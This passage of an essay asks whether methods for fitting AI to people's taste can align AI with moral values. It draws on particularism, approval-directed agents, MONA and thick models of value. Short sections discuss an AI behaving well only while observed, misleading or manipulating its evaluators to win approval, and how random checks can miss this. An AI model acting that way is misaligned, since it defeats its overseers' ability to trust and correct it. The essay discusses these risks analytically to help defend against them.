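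The evidence for such reliability is still limited. TasteBench's experts disagreed about only three pairs in 250, and the annotators who preferred the trained model's stories were comparing them with stories by a small, fairly weak writer. Neither study shows whether an AI judge can choose well between two good drafts, or recognise merit in a kind of writing absent from its training data.

The customer can run a small test. She could choose between the drafts in each of her ten closest pairs, repeating the choices on several days so that her own inconsistency matters less. She could then ask an AI model to judge the same pairs without telling it her choices. Where they differ, she can ask the model to defend its choice, then look at the drafts again. If she can now see what it described, as a viewer does with a good critic, the model has helped her judge better. If it drops its choice as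 soon as she objects, she has learned nothing about the drafts.

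## Whether the method for taste carries over to moral values

If the customer misjudges a draft, the worst result is a dull ghost story. Mistakes can do more harm when AI developers use people's choices to teach models how to treat people. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that philosophers increasingly doubt the assumption behind this approach, that a machine matching people's preferences also shares their values.

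### Moral judgement also outruns principles

Sibley's claim that no list of features settles a judgement of taste closely resembles particularism in ethics. Particularism's best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that moral thought "in no way depends" on a supply of moral principles, as PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes him. He argues mainly that the same fact can count differently in different cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the company is too gloomy. If the remark would also be offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, or even a reason to keep quiet.

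Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, reply that a longer rule could mention the offence and the gloom, and that people recognise ungrammatical sentences by intuition even though grammar has rules. Both replies are sound, and moral experts who cannot state a rule may still be following one, as the chick sexers were. But someone who has to instruct an AI system today needs the rule, and nobody has produced a complete one.

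Moral words raise the same difficulty. Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they both describe and evaluate an action, whereas "wrong" is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* counts aesthetic concepts such as "banal" as thick too. John McDowell argued that no neutral description covers exactly the cases that a thick word does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains his argument with the word "chaste". McDowell thinks an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could not apply it correctly to new cases. If the word were only a description with approval attached, she could do so by learning the description.

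He asserts this claim about what a learner can do but does not test it. A language model that uses "chaste" correctly would not refute him, because it has learned from text full of the approval and disapproval that the outsider lacks. If he is right, "never be cruel" is much like "show restraint", since it helps only a reader who can already recognise cruelty. But learning from examples carries a moral risk, because a model that learns how a community uses "lewd" may also pick up condemnation that the community ought to give up.

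### Approval in place of a definition

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later led the backflip experiment, proposed a way to guide an AI system without first defining what is good. The system estimates how highly a person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such systems approval-directed agents. The overseer can reject an action as cruel without defining cruelty, just as the customer rejects a draft.

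Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm when an agent follows its overseer's ratings. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves half-heartedly, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it against everyone's wishes. The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to its overseer, so in chess it would pass over a brilliant move that the overseer would mistake for a blunder.

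Rating actions is also supposed to prevent deception. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, explains why. A system that seeks high ratings can get them by tricking or brainwashing the person who gives them. An approval-directed agent instead judges a plan by what that person would think of it now, and they would be appalled by a plan to brainwash them.

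Byrnes describes two unsolved problems. People cannot inspect the billions of plans a system may consider, so the system needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and that stand-in may be wrong. The overseer also cannot judge a plan he doesn't understand, such as one for technology nobody has invented yet. Byrnes finds some encouragement in human pride. A man who admires an honest friend usually won't trick that friend into thinking he is honest too, because he can imagine what the friend would think of the trick. But one reader objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it departs from what is actually good.

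Google DeepMind has developed a related method called MONA, which Filan (2025) discussed with David Lindner, a researcher there. MONA trains a system to take actions that a person thinks are good in general, and does not reward the system for what those actions lead to later. The system therefore has less incentive to pursue a scheme that takes several steps to work.

### Reasons that others can demand

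Moral decisions can require a justification that matters of taste don't. A customer can prefer the sixth draft without explaining why, but a landlord who evicts a family owes them a reason beyond the feeling that it was right.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if it breaks principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. On his account, someone who calls an eviction wrong is committed to there being such a principle, even if she can't state it. Particularists can answer that the landlord owes the family reasons but not a general rule. Both sides accept that a wrong action must be wrong because of something else about it. Sibley thought the same of gracefulness, so moral judgements and judgements of taste both depend on reasons. Morality differs from taste in that the people affected are entitled to hear the reasons and dispute them.

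Experiments on choice blindness suggest that the reasons people give are often poor guides to what caused their choices. This matters less when a landlord decides to evict a family than it does for taste. "They owe three months' rent" can help to justify the eviction even if it wasn't the landlord's motive, and if the claim is false, the family can show that.

A record of choices doesn't include the reasons for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups that rank free speech and content moderation differently. One argues that free speech helps people find the truth, and the other that harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. A model of their preferences records only the opposite rankings, as if one group liked Canary wine and the other didn't.

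People also need to know what to expect from one another, which is a common argument for principles. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* quotes Dancy's reply that we can rely on people to do what is right, by and large, just as we rely on them to act sensibly. That is plausible for neighbours with similar upbringings, but less reassuring about an AI system whose judgement in new situations nobody has seen.

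### Errors with no next round

A selection loop corrects mistakes by offering another batch, but this does not help when an action cannot be undone. Approval-directed agents partly avoid this problem because the judgement comes before the action. However, that judgement must reflect how bad a mistake would be, and the ways people usually judge outputs may not convey that.

Christiano describes an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its overseer knows whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a longer road, and the overseer rates the better route 1 and the other 0. The agent expects a rating of 0.99 for the bridge and 0.01 for the road, so it takes the bridge.

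A rating out of ten may not help. Suppose the overseer would give the bridge 10 if it holds and 1 if it collapses, and the road 9 in either case. The expected rating for the bridge is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91,

which still beats the road. The agent will choose the road only if the overseer rates it above 9.91, which means treating the lost time as trivial beside the collapse. A single pairwise comparison leaves out the size of the disaster altogether.

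Other harms build up slowly, and the correction comes too late. Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. Many moral mistakes are small, and someone who sends a tactless email can apologise, so the objection is stronger when the damage is harder to repair.

### People who are harmed but not asked

Suppose a landlord has an AI model write several letters to his tenants and picks the one that feels most effective. After twenty rounds of this, the letters may suit him perfectly and frighten the tenants into leaving a home they had a right to keep. The method has fitted the letters to the landlord's preferences, as intended, but his judgement was the wrong one to rely on.

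Adding the tenants to the judges would help, but counting votes might not protect them. If a plan saves nine neighbours a little money but forces the tenth out of her home, it wins by nine votes to one. Pooling tastes also overrides the minority, but an outvoted reader only gets a story she doesn't like. Some of those a decision harms, such as animals and people not yet born, cannot judge at all.

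Organisations can overlook people's interests even when they collect a lot of feedback. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommendation system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. Collecting more clicks won't recover the information that each of these measures leaves out.

### Good behaviour under observation

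When a customer judges a paragraph of a ghost story, she may miss a fault, but she is reading the same text she will receive. People who judge how an AI agent behaves see only some of its actions and have to trust that the rest are similar, though the agent could behave well only while it is observed.

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, compares this to what economists call hidden action, as when an insured person takes risks that the insurer can't observe. Suppose a system acts wrongly 1% of the time and cannot tell which actions people will check. The chance that 300 random checks all miss the problem is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the system can tell when people are checking, 300 clean results may be no evidence of how it acts the rest of the time. Even when evaluators see the output, training on their approval can teach a model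 to mislead them. Secret checks and records of what the system did would help more than asking evaluators to examine the output more closely.

### Norms for a role

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to start from preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the view that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents should do so, and that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies the preferences of a person or a group. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. People may also hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale, and their preferences change with time and context.

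Their paper mentions a further problem for anyone who learns values from choices. A common model gives the probability of choosing option *c* as

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is how much the person values the option and *β* is how reliably she picks what she values. Change the sign of both *β* and *U*, and the product is the same. Her choices therefore fit equally well with a person who has the opposite values and reliably picks what she dislikes. Nobody would believe that of the ghost-story customer, but we rule it out with common sense and not with data. Common sense is less help with someone who scrolls through videos every night until three. He may value them, or he may be choosing against his own values.

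Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward from people's choices suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. They argue that in other cases an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should help negotiate them. Different systems could then serve different purposes under different norms.

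On this view, a preference that nobody can put into words should still guide decisions within a role, but it can't set the role's limits. A writing assistant can use the customer's feel for understatement to choose between two drafts, but it can't steal a line from a living author, however much the customer loves it.

People still need unstated judgement to apply norms. "A good assistant" is no easier to apply than "adequate spacing" in the health code, and somebody has to decide what it requires in cases the negotiators never discussed. The proposal is also a research agenda, and much of the negotiating remains to be worked out.

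### Telling values from tastes

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values with more structure, in what they call thick models of value. These models should separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. They should also record how values support one another, for example that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. If a user asks for health advice, the assistant might work out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

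They think plain text, whether a prompt or a written list of principles, is too loose for this. Their example of what goes wrong is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The moderators have a text that forbids certain words but nothing that represents why those words are harmful.

Under this proposal, a choice that nobody can explain would count for less, since it could come from a value, a habit or an advertisement. That would protect the man who scrolls until three in the morning from having his scrolling treated as something he values. It might also discount a real value that someone can't yet express. A care worker may feel that a new routine is wrong months before anyone can call it demeaning, and a system that treated her unease as a taste would ignore the best evidence it had of a problem.

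The structure could also help reveal such values. Edelman and colleagues note that finding out whether someone values integrity requires asking about the right conflicts, such as truthfulness against kindness, or a promise that has become costly to keep. The person could answer by choosing, without using the word "integrity". But they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so nobody knows how well the models would distinguish values from tastes in practice.

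### What language can carry

LaCroix argues that AI systems cannot robustly share people's values unless the two can communicate in language, though he doesn't claim that language is enough. He reasons that two parties with the same goal can still fail if they don't share information. Suppose one player thinks of a number from 1 to 100, and both players win a prize if the other guesses it. Their interests are identical, but they will win only 1% of the time unless the first player can tell the second the number. Values are far more complicated than numbers, and LaCroix thinks behaviour is too ambiguous to convey them, since many different aims can explain the same action.

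He also says that language can transfer information to any degree of detail, which is doubtful for taste. Yet he explains the success of neural networks partly by their ability to capture knowledge that people find hard to put into rules. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, compares refining an AI picture over several rounds to a witness's work with a police artist. The witness describes a face, the artist draws it, and the drawing shapes what the witness recalls and says next. The process starts with language but also depends heavily on recognition.

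LaCroix's case is stronger for moral values, because people can often judge an action from a description. Generalists and particularists mostly agree that we can know an action would be wrong before anyone takes it, whereas people can't tell from a summary whether a ghost story is any good. So if an AI system can describe its plans, people can reject a disastrous one before the system carries it out. This works only if the description is honest and includes what matters, and the system may not be able to identify what matters to the people judging it.

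### Art that changes what people like

The arguments so far suggest that an AI system needs to match people's moral values more securely than their taste. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that a complete match with people's aesthetic values would be undesirable. She supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's view that AI should align only moderately with human values.

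In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Alice Helliwell*, Helliwell and her hosts discuss Van Gogh's paintings and Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which many people disliked before they came to admire them. A system that had learned exactly what audiences liked in 1913 would have avoided Stravinsky's dissonance. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) reports that image models aligned with general taste tended to produce conventionally beautiful pictures even when the prompt asked for something else.

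The best objection comes from one of the hosts, who suggests that Van Gogh may have shown people more of what they already valued, such as beauty, rather than creating a new value. A fully aligned system would then have favoured his paintings too. Helliwell answers that a system learns people's values from their preferences and behaviour, so it has no access to values that people have not yet discovered in themselves. She would concede the point if somebody found a way to give it that access.

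Her answer works against systems that copy people's current choices, as developers usually train them to do. It doesn't show that departing from those choices is good in itself. We remember Van Gogh because later viewers changed their minds, but we have forgotten the painters nobody ever came to like. A sensible compromise is to let the generator offer things few people want yet and leave people free to reject them, much as happened with the skull on Picbreeder.

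People's current moral views can be mistaken too. One of the hosts mentions slavery, and an AI system that matched the majority's values when slavery was legal would have helped to preserve it. So Helliwell's argument applies to moral values as well as art. But people can't walk away from a system that acts on moral views they reject the way they can from a painting they dislike. The system may offer them an argument they have never considered, as a painter offers a picture, but it should not act on it without their agreement.

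Helliwell's own thought experiment shows a limit to artistic freedom. Some restaurants serve dinner in the dark so that guests notice the taste more. She imagines an AI system that takes this idea further by permanently damaging people's sight to give them a richer experience. The plan is creative and might even have some aesthetic value, but a richer experience of food could not justify the harm.

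| | Taste in one's own ghost story | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| Who may judge | The reader | Everyone affected, or someone who speaks for them |
| Cost of an error | A wasted draft | Sometimes severe or permanent |
| Whether reasons are owed | No | Usually, to the people affected |
| Whether feedback arrives in time | Yes, before she uses the draft | Often only after the harm |

Some cases involve both taste and moral values. The look of a new tower is a matter of taste, but the neighbours will live with it for decades, so the architect owes them an explanation and a chance to respond before construction starts. A letter of condolence matters morally, but the sender may do best to read three drafts and trust her feeling about which one is kind.
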